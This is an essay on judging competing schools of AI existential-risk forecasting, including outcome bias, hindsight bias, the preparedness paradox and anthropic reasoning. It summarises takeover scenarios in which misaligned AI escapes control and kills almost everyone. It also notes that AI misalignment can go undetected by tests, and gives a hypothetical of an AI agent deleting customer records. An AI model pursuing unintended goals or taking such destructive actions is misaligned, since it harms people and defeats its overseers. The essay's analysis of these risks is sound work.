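# Judging rival schools of thought on AI risk before the outcome is known

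## What the schools disagree about and why waiting for the result is no test

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Computer scientists, forecasters, philosophers and officials disagree by an unusually wide margin about how large the risk is. Some well-informed people put the chance above 90 per cent, and others put it well below 1 per cent. These estimates rest on different accounts of cause and effect. People who share an account of where AI is heading and how dangerous it is form a school, and much of the public argument is between four schools.

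### The four schools

The imminent-superintelligence school expects AI to automate AI research soon and then far exceed human abilities, with a serious risk that people lose control of it. Its best-known statement is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario based on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Early in 2026, the fictional leading company makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. By January 2027 its AI can triple the pace, and during that year AI overtakes all humans at all tasks. The scenario has two endings. In one, AI systems with goals their makers never intended kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and, with some luck, avoids this catastrophe. The team considered 2027 the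 single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP that they tried to get the main points right and knew that many of the details were unlikely.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the normal-technology school its name in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean trivial. They argue that AI changes society when people use it, and that use lags far behind invention. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. The last of these stages is diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, and each stage has its own speed limit. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cites air traffic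 control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. A cleverer AI system does not remove such obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect transformation to take decades, and they think people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lead the default-catastrophe school. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their thesis, which in the wording Lawfare quotes covers any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Their reason is that engineers grow such systems instead of crafting them, setting up a training process without writing the resulting behaviour by hand. *The problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, adds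 that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans, so not knowing which goals it will have is no reason to expect even odds. MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term.

The sceptical forecasters have no manifesto. Most are superforecasters, people who have proved accurate in short-range forecasting tournaments. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on existential risks, whose results Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, or, as the philosopher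 Dan Williams writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), "Crazy things rarely happen." They also distrust long chains of theoretical argument.

### Several disagreements in one

The schools disagree about more than the speed of progress, though speed gets most of the attention. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls the date of superintelligence "highly uncertain", anywhere from two to perhaps twenty years away, and still treats extinction as the default consequence. If superintelligence arrived in 2040, the timing in *AI 2027* would look poor, but MIRI's main thesis would be unaffected.

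The size and timing of AI's effects are a separate question from how fast capabilities advance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect impacts to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they do not predict that capabilities will hit a wall. In their guide they warn readers not to adopt the normal-technology view because one model disappoints, or to drop it because of one breakthrough. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which Williams lists among the signs of rapid progress, is little evidence against their thesis.

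The schools are closer than their reputations suggest on whether AI acquires dangerous goals. In November 2025 the two teams published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, through the magazine Asterisk. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values and expectations, and that AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. But Narayanan and Kapoor think other means of control will help manage the problem, while the *AI 2027* team expects those means to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

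The schools also disagree about how well society will respond. In a slide presentation of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of our preparedness for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". The default-catastrophe school disagrees. Assumptions about society's response also affect forecasts that seem to concern technology alone. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, announced in 2026 that its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for government slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had not been allowing for them.

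The two best-known schools disagree about which question divides them. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project says the biggest disagreement is over its expectation that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed such a loop in their original essay because they think the obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the AI system and can't be removed by better technical design. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if the loop occurs.

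A person can therefore be right on one matter and wrong on another, and the same may be true of a whole school. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario whose technical predictions Narayanan and Kapoor call "eerily accurate". He has conceded that its predictions about social effects pointed the wrong way. Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments count against the speed and scale that the superintelligence camp expects, but not against the direction.

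Narayanan and Kapoor give mixed advice on whether to accept some parts of a worldview and reject others. They write that a reader can coherently accept their economic case without their safety case, since the two sets of arguments barely overlap. But they also warn that mixing their worldview with that of *AI 2027* risks an inconsistent hodgepodge, and that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about all of it. The first remark is the better guide for judging the schools, because slow uptake of AI in hospitals and law firms is no evidence that a laboratory can control its strongest system.

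### What a probability means for an event that happens once

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. It becomes a forecast when someone attaches it to a stated event, usually with a date. The forecast resolves when the answer becomes known under rules fixed beforehand. The rules matter a good deal. In 2024, for example, more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a combined 96 per cent probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought that, under such a definition, it meant little for policy.

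For car accidents, a probability can stand for a long-run frequency. An insurer who gives a driver a 5 per cent chance of a crash this year means that about one in twenty similar drivers will have one. A one-off event, such as how the twenty-first century turns out, has no long-run frequency, so its probability has to express a degree of belief. This is usually explained in terms of a bet. Someone with a credence of 0.2 regards 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. A single outcome cannot prove a credence wrong unless that credence was 0 or 1. But a judge can check a forecaster's record over many questions, for example whether the things they call 20 per cent likely happen about a fifth of the time.

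Most estimates of risk begin with a reference class, the set of past cases that the analyst treats as similar to the new one. Every event belongs to many such sets, and the estimate depends on which one the analyst chooses. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, gives the example of Greece possibly leaving the eurozone. No country had ever left as of 2015, so the case looked unique. But it could also be classed as a potential negotiation failure, withdrawal from an international agreement or forced currency conversion, all of which have past cases from which to estimate a rate.

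The candidate reference classes fit AI much worse. Analysts have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, gathered benchmarks from several classes and found that interpreting and combining them took a number of decisions about the data. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would be no better. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that such a count would yield a very low chance of extinction, and that the estimate would apply to today's systems instead of the future ones people fear. Some of the disagreement between the schools comes from the choice of reference class. People who class advanced AI as a new technology have a reassuring record to cite, since no new technology has wiped out humanity, while those who class it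 as the arrival of a more intelligent species have a record that includes the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay that forecasts of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to be useful for policy. They reject all three ways a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a trusted model, and an appeal to the forecaster's own judgment. Induction fails because there is no reference class. Deduction works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate from physics how big an impact would ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technical progress and governance. Forecasters' own judgments vary widely: in the 2022 tournament,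 the estimates of an AI expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile differed by a factor of at least 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't justify the judgment either, because errors about rare events barely affect it. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts are needed to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead. The answer is around a hundred million under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading probabilities. Those figures assume that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, much of the luck cancels out and the number drops to roughly a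 hundred thousand. Nobody will answer that many such questions either, so the argument still holds.

The essay also assumes that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a restriction on openly releasing AI models, for example, needs more justification than a number alone can provide.

The obvious reply is that acting without a probability estimate still implies one. Suppose a restriction would do society 1 unit of harm and reliably prevent a loss of 1,000. A government that weighs harms against benefits and rejects the restriction is acting as if the chance of the loss were below one in a thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor have implied a number too. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her own view techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per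 cent, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own threshold for optimism near 0.015 per cent. A reader commenting on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, made the same point by asking how, if everything is so uncertain, they can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argued more generally that probabilities for such events are useful and can inform policy.

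Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this. They wrote that the burden of evidence is asymmetric and falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is defensible as a rule about who owes the public a justification, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small, and it doesn't help anyone work out which school is right. The reply is also limited, because we can infer only a bound on the probability from a decision, such as "below one in a thousand", and only if we know how well the restriction would have worked. So the numbers are hard to avoid even though they are hard to trust, and the practical problem is to find out which of them deserve more trust.

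### Why the final result is a poor test

Governments have to decide about restrictions now and cannot wait for the outcome. The 2022 tournament's question about extinction, for example, runs to 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves grant that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. The next few years may not settle much either. In July 2025 Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the near term. They wrote in the joint statement that they were surprised the effort failed.

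If humanity survives to 2100, the outcome will barely distinguish the AI experts' forecasts from the superforecasters' in the tournament. The median expert gave survival a probability of 97 per cent and the median superforecaster gave it 99.62 per cent, so after nearly eighty years of waiting, survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. It would be much stronger evidence against the default-catastrophe school, but only if somebody had built a superintelligence with something like present methods. MIRI's figure of 90 per cent assumes that governments do not stop the work, so it would remain untested if they did. Survival alone also cannot show whether the danger was always small or whether people heeded the warnings in time.

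*AI 2027* makes concrete predictions in the hope that it will be possible "to evaluate years later who was right", but in the worse of its two endings no one is left to do so. Anyone who can compare forecasts of extinction with the outcome lives in a world where extinction has not happened, so the comparison can only count against the pessimists.

A fair judge first has to separate how well someone reasoned from how things turned out, and then write down what each school predicts before looking at the evidence. Next, the judge decides how to score forecasts that have resolved, how little one event can show, and how much an observation should change a credence. The judge then looks for questions that will resolve soon and on which the schools expect different answers, and chooses a way to handle forecasts that nobody can check in time. Only after these steps does the judge examine the forecasting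 records, the evidence on what AI can do and how widely people use it, and the evidence on how the models behave and whether people can control them.

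## Separate the quality of a judgment from how things turned out

Outcome bias means rating a decision or judgment by how things turned out instead of by what could be known when someone made it. It can distort a comparison of the schools because some of their smaller forecasts have already come true or failed, and people can easily judge the reasoning behind those forecasts by the results alone. Psychologists have measured this bias, mostly with decisions far simpler than forecasts about AI.

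### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. One concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The two versions of the case differed only in whether the operation succeeded or the man died. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably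 kept the gap small.

A death might be evidence that the physician overlooked something. To rule that out, Baron and Hershey gave 40 other participants a set of gambles and told them that a fair roulette wheel settled each one and that the person choosing had no information they lacked. In one gamble, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he turned it down. Taking the $200 averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

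In the fifth experiment, participants preferred the lucky decision-maker to the better one. They imagined a fellow student drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In two versions of the story, the student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the equal one. Both cards were red in one version and black in the other. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of red ones, so the student who lost had chosen better than the student who won. But of the 29 participants who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

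These samples were small. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, after registering their hypotheses in advance. Each person saw only one version. The physician's decision was rated 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The gaps were 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. However, the replication covers only one scenario, and nobody rated the decision without hearing a result, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings more than failure lowers them.

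Believing that outcomes shouldn't affect how we judge a decision does little to prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no showed the bias anyway. In the replication, most people thought outcomes should count, but the 44 who disagreed still rated the successful decision higher than the failed one (1.71 versus 0.96).

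### Hindsight bias and near misses

Hindsight bias is a related error in which people who know what happened think it was more likely beforehand than it seemed at the time. It makes outcome bias worse, because a judge who believes a disaster was foreseeable will blame whoever failed to foresee it.

The classic experiments date from 1975 and are described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a little-known event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four ways it could have ended. Some students were told no result, and others were told that one of the four had happened, which was false for three of the four groups. All of them then estimated how probable each ending had been. On average, students told no result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per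 cent, and those told the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. Hearing a result raised its estimated probability in all 24 such comparisons, by 10.8 points on average. When Fischhoff told a new group to answer as if they did not know the result, the rise was still 9.2 points.

The result also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this detail much more relevant than students who believed the Gurkhas had won. In the same way, someone judging an old essay on AI may notice the paragraph that later events confirmed and skim the rest.

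People misremember their own forecasts too. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students tried to recall their answers. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events that had not.

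Attempts to replicate the 1975 finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in its main comparison and a pooled effect of only 0.12. Hundreds of other papers report hindsight bias in other settings, so it is probably real, but its size clearly depends on the setting and the population. The evidence for outcome bias in the surgery case is stronger. Written forecasts are useful either way, because nobody then has to rely on memory.

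People also misjudge decisions that lead to near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space project that ended in success, failure, or a near miss, where only chance prevented failure. The manager in the near miss got about the same ratings as the one whose mission succeeded, and both were rated significantly higher than the one whose mission failed. In further studies, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

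Whether a near miss is good or bad news depends on what prevented the harm. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article from an association of workplace-safety professionals, reports a distinction between "resilient" near misses, in which precautions prevented the harm, and "vulnerable" ones, in which luck did. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer records and the company recovers them from a backup. If the company makes backups every night, the incident is mildly reassuring. If the only backup existed because an employee had happened to copy the files that morning, the incident should worry the company nearly as much as losing the records would have. Counting harms alone would miss this difference, because no harm occurred in either case.

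### When an outcome is fair evidence about judgment

Ignoring results altogether would be absurd. People choose surgeons and weather services by their results, and a school whose forecasts kept failing would deserve less trust. Baron and Hershey accept this and identify two conditions under which a result should affect how we grade a judgment.

The first is that the decision-maker knew things the judge does not. Suppose half of all physicians operate only when the risk of death is 8 per cent, and the other half, who are less careful, operate when it is 24 per cent. A judge who cannot see the risk and learns that a patient died should suspect carelessness, because a death is three times as likely under a careless physician. Once the judge learns that the risk was 8 per cent, the death is no longer evidence of carelessness. Some participants in the surgery experiments may have reasoned this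 way despite their instructions. That would help explain why the gap was larger for physicians than for patients, since physicians might be expected to know more than they say, but it can't explain the roulette wheel case.

The second condition is a run of similar cases. We can learn a little about the mix of an unknown deck from one card, and a great deal from fifty. If a physician puts the risk of death at 8 per cent, a single death is ordinary bad luck, but 24 deaths in 100 operations would show that the figure was wrong. Fischhoff makes the same point about history. A historian who had seen several wars just like the one in Nepal could learn from the next one, but nobody can disprove a claim that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7 per cent, or 98.6 per cent.

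The AI dispute contains both kinds of case. Dozens of forecasts about test scores or company revenue resolve, and a judge can learn a good deal about the forecasters from the results. Superintelligence would arrive only once. The schools also differ in how much of their information is public. Narayanan and Kapoor argue from published evidence, so a judge can assess most of their reasoning directly. An employee who warns about an unreleased system may be relying on experiments that outsiders have never seen. The judge can then learn more from the outcome, since it is one of the few clues to what the employee knew.

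A result can also count against a theory without counting against the person who held it. If AI agents spread through hospitals within a year, that would be evidence against the normal-technology account of slow diffusion, and anyone who held the account should become less confident in it. But it would not show that they had reasoned badly in 2025, when decades of slow adoption were the best evidence available. A judge therefore needs to assess how well each school reasoned from what it knew separately from how well its account of the world is holding up, because letting the second assessment determine the first is outcome bias.

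### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Forecasts of catastrophe are also hard to judge because people act on them. If a warning leads to precautions that work, the disaster never comes and the warning looks like a false alarm. This is the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the Year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so "00" could mean 1900. In the late 1990s some experts warned of failures in banking, power and transport. Governments and companies repaired or replaced their software, which by common estimates cost several hundred billion dollars worldwide. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

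The danger was partly real. Programmers found and fixed faults in actual code, and some that they missed did harm. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, because its software miscalculated their ages. A ground system that processed images from American spy satellites also failed when the date changed.

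But Y2K fits the paradox less well than its admirers suggest. Italy, Russia and some other countries started late and spent far less, yet they also had few serious failures, as did many small businesses that did nothing. The economist John Quiggin argued from such comparisons, in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), that much of the spending was unnecessary and that fixing systems as they failed would often have been cheaper. Defenders of the effort reply that the late starters depended less on computers and bought software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired. Both replies have some force, but neither justifies the predictions of general collapse, which were probably exaggerated even for a world that had done much less to prepare. The more modest warning, that unrepaired programs would get dates wrong, was correct.

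We can say that much about the Year 2000 problem because some countries and firms were less protected than others, which made comparison possible. We won't be able to compare our world with one that ignored the warnings about AI. Smaller comparisons may still be possible, such as between companies that did and didn't adopt a safeguard, or between the same model with and without it. Without some such comparison, anyone whose prediction has failed can use "our warning prevented it" as an excuse. A school that wants credit for prevention should be able to say who acted, what they changed, and how the change blocked the route to disaster that the school had described.

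Many warnings need no such defence, because the people who gave them never said that the disaster would probably happen. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 20 per cent chance thinks a safe result is more likely. A safe result favours a rival who said 1 per cent, but only slightly. A 20 per cent chance may also justify expensive precautions, just as a much smaller chance of fire justifies insuring a house, even if the house never burns down. Listeners tend to hear "20 per cent" as "it will happen" when the speaker sounds alarmed. *AI 2027* risks a similar misreading, since its team's median dates fell after the year in the title.

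### What survivors can learn from having survived

People can only look back on a history in which humanity survived. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this distorts estimates of risk, because our past cannot include a disaster that would have prevented anyone from being here. They had asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes in mind. A simple version of their model shows the effect.

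Let p be the probability that a certain kind of catastrophe strikes in some period, and q the probability that it leaves no observers if it does. Of all the possible histories, a share 1 − p contains no catastrophe, a share p(1 − q) contains one that somebody survives, and a share pq ends with nobody to look back. Among the histories that still have observers, the proportion containing a catastrophe is therefore

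p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

If p is 10 per cent and q is 90 per cent, this proportion is about 1.1 per cent. Survivors who took it for the true rate would underestimate the danger about ninefold. As q approaches 1, their record becomes blank however large p is. The "shadow" of the title is the part of the past where such events would be missing.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the conclusion and denies that the historical record is biased in the way a sample of survivors would be. An older story by the philosopher John Leslie gives the intuition. A firing squad of fifty marksmen shoots at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but surviving is still strong evidence that the marksmen meant to miss.

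The arithmetic can be made to support either side, which helps to show where they part. Suppose n periods have passed with k catastrophes, all of them survived. For a given p and q, the probability of that whole history is proportional to

pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ (1 − q)ᵏ.

If q is known, the last factor is the same for every value of p, so it doesn't affect how those values compare. The record then supports the same estimate of p as it would if the catastrophes were harmless, and there is no shadow. The shadow returns only if we treat survival as given before looking at the record, which means dividing by (1 − pq)ⁿ, the probability of surviving all n periods. If every catastrophe is fatal (q = 1 and k = 0), the expression without its last factor and the divisor both equal (1 − p)ⁿ. The result is 1 for every p, so a clean record gives no evidence about p.

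The two sides disagree about whether our own survival is evidence about the risk or only a precondition for asking about it. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can say that in a large enough universe, somebody would survive somewhere to ask this question at almost any level of risk. Critics can answer that our evidence is about this planet, where a high risk would probably have left no one alive. Philosophers have not agreed on a general rule for such reasoning, but the critics have the stronger argument here. A person who knew the odds before the dangerous period began would plan to lower their estimate of the risk if they survived, and it is odd to abandon that plan after surviving.

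Even if the critics are right, humanity's long survival offers limited reassurance about AI. It is evidence that the old hazards were seldom fatal, but it is little evidence about machines more capable than people, because nobody has lived alongside them before.

The critics' argument also leaves the problem of how to score forecasts of extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 20 per cent chance in each of 100 worlds, and it happens in exactly 20. The forecaster's figure is correct, but in the 80 worlds where anyone survives to check it, a rival who said 1 per cent scores better. Survivors can properly treat their survival as some evidence for the rival's view, but not as showing that the forecaster reasoned badly, because nobody is left to see the results that would have raised the forecaster's average score.

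### A procedure for grading

Good intentions did not protect the people in the experiments, so a judge has to take practical steps to guard against the same error. Four steps would help, and the first two should be taken when the forecast is made.

1. Record the information available. The forecaster writes down the probability, the date, the main evidence and the reasons, including what would have been said on the other side. For an old forecast the judge reconstructs this from documents of the time and leaves out anything published later.
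2. State the forecast conditional on action and on inaction. The forecaster gives one probability for the case where governments or companies take a named measure and another for the case where they do not.
3. Grade the reasoning before learning the result. If the judge already knows it, somebody who doesn't can do the grading, or the judge can mix forecasts that failed with forecasts that succeeded and have a colleague remove the clues.
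4. Ask what grade the same reasoning would have received under the opposite result. Any difference needs a justification, such as private information that the result has brought to light.

The second step removes much false disagreement. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent without a safeguard and 2 per cent with it, and thinks it 75 per cent likely that governments will require the safeguard. The overall forecast is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 2, or 6.5 per cent. A second forecaster with identical beliefs might tell a newspaper "20 per cent", meaning the risk without the safeguard, and their forecasts would seem to differ threefold. MIRI's "upward of 90%" is likewise conditional on inaction. Comparing it with the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, which allows for any government action, overstates the disagreement by an unknown amount, though hardly enough to close the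 gap.

In a conditional forecast, only one of the two conditions will occur, so the probability given for the other can never be checked against an outcome, and a judge can assess it only by the reasoning behind it. Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because governments are most likely to act when the danger looks worst. A forecaster could therefore honestly give catastrophe a higher probability if governments act than if they don't, much as people who have just been treated by an ambulance crew are in worse health than people who have not. A careless reader would conclude that the safeguard does harm. To avoid this, the question should be what would happen if governments imposed the measure for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as the result of a lottery.

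The fourth step is easiest to carry out now, while the large outcomes are still unknown. A judge can imagine rereading the sceptical forecasters' case for slow change in 2045, after an AI disaster that most people survived, and ask whether it would seem a sensible use of base rates or complacent. The judge can do the same with the default-catastrophe school's argument about unknown goals, imagining ten peaceful years with superintelligent machines, and ask whether it would seem prudent or hysterical. If the verdict on either argument changes sharply with the imagined outcome, the judge has not yet found out how good that argument is.

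## Fix what each school predicts before looking at the evidence

Suppose a new AI system can do most of a junior lawyer's work, and two years later law firms employ as many juniors as before. The imminent-superintelligence school could cite the system as a sign that AI will soon automate research, and the normal-technology school could cite the unchanged number of juniors as a sign of slow diffusion. To tell whether the evidence supports either view, anyone judging the schools needs a record of what each expected beforehand, especially what it thought would not happen.

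### Popper, Lakatos and Meehl

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He later contrasted Einstein's theory of gravity, which the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted by showing that starlight did not bend near the Sun, with Alfred Adler's psychology, which could explain equally well why one man would drown a child and another would die saving one. Probability forecasts don't fit Popper's rule exactly, because an event with a 5 per cent chance sometimes happens. Popper proposed that scientists agree in advance to treat very improbable results as ruled out. A judge can do much the same by asking each school which outcomes it considers very improbable.

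Imre Lakatos objected that good theories often survive a failed prediction, and should. In his account, a research programme has a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of supporting assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. When Uranus departed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the discrepancy. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. He thought it could be rational to stay with a degenerating programme for a while,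 as long as its supporters admitted how badly it was doing.

The psychologist Paul Meehl asked when a theory has earned the right to be patched. In simplified form, his starting point in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) was that a prediction never follows from a theory alone:

(T and A and C) → O.

Here T is the theory, A the supporting assumptions, C the claim that nothing else interfered, and O the predicted observation. If O fails to appear, at least one of T, A and C is false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone. Meehl argued that supporters may reasonably blame A or C if the theory already has "money in the bank", meaning that its predictions have come true in ways that would be a strange coincidence if it were false. A theory of climate gains no support from correctly predicting some rain in April, but it gains a great deal from predicting how many millimetres will fall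 on which days, even if it is slightly off.

By this standard, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario makes his later forecasts about technology more credible, since even his rivals praise its technical accuracy. It doesn't do the same for his forecasts about society, because the scenario's social predictions were wrong about the direction of change.

### From a worldview to predictions

The judge should start from the school's own texts, preferably dated ones, because opponents tend to drop the qualifications. The judge should then separate the core claim from the supporting assumptions. To tell them apart, the judge can ask whether the school's members would give up their view if a given claim proved false. MIRI's thesis does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, so the date is a supporting assumption.

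Then the judge lists what the school says will not happen. Supporters seldom volunteer this, and it is usually more informative than what they expect to happen, because rival schools share many expectations. Each item needs a date and a probability. "Adoption will be slow" cannot be tested until somebody specifies how much adoption and by when. If the school gives no figure, the judge can propose one but should say that it did not come from the school.

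Finally, the school's members should approve the summary. The economist Bryan Caplan (2011) suggested a demanding version of this, the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. Someone who can pass as a believer probably understands the belief. In the procedure quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests* page, Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was the impostor.

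Narayanan and Kapoor's exchange with Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* team, suggests that people would often fail such a test. Alexander wrote a long response to their essay. They replied in their AI as Normal Technology guide that he had mostly talked past them and that the cruxes he identified were not theirs. They had read what he wrote on one topic several times and still could not work out where they disagreed with him.

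A school asked to approve a summary of its views may prefer one so vague that no evidence could contradict it, and its members may disagree with one another. The judge should ask them to approve the specific predictions as well as the summary's general spirit, and should not let them veto claims they have already published.

### A thesis its authors call almost tautological

It is hard to tell exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor are claiming. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute aims to state a worldview instead of defending a proposition, and it presents "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. In the guide, they call their thesis "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim". If the thesis were literally a tautology, no evidence could support it, because it could not have been false.

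They don't mean this literally, only that the thesis seems obvious to anyone who shares their understanding of cause and effect, just as the rival view seems obvious to its own supporters. They also accept that they might be wrong. The thesis does rule some things out. For example, it implies that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when they develop it. A disaster caused by a system that had never left its developer's laboratory would contradict this, unless deployment includes a company's internal use. Proponents of the thesis should be asked now whether it does, because their answer would be worth much less after such a disaster.

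The *AI 2027* team has often asked Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, to describe the future in more detail. They answer that 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025", but they decline to write a scenario for 2035 or 2045. They see a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values that reinforce one another, and they argue that scenario forecasting is meaningful only within the superintelligence worldview. In their own view, people and institutions could bring about radically different futures, even the one in *AI 2027*. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would look like but could not have predicted computers.

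This justifies not telling a detailed story, but it is a poor reason to set no limits on what could happen. Someone in 1780 who knew nothing of electricity could still have confidently predicted that steam engines would not do most of England's farm work by 1790. The essay also says it aims to describe "the median outcome", which implies that faster change is about as likely as slower change. It therefore makes a forecast, though without probabilities, and it says it tries to include predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

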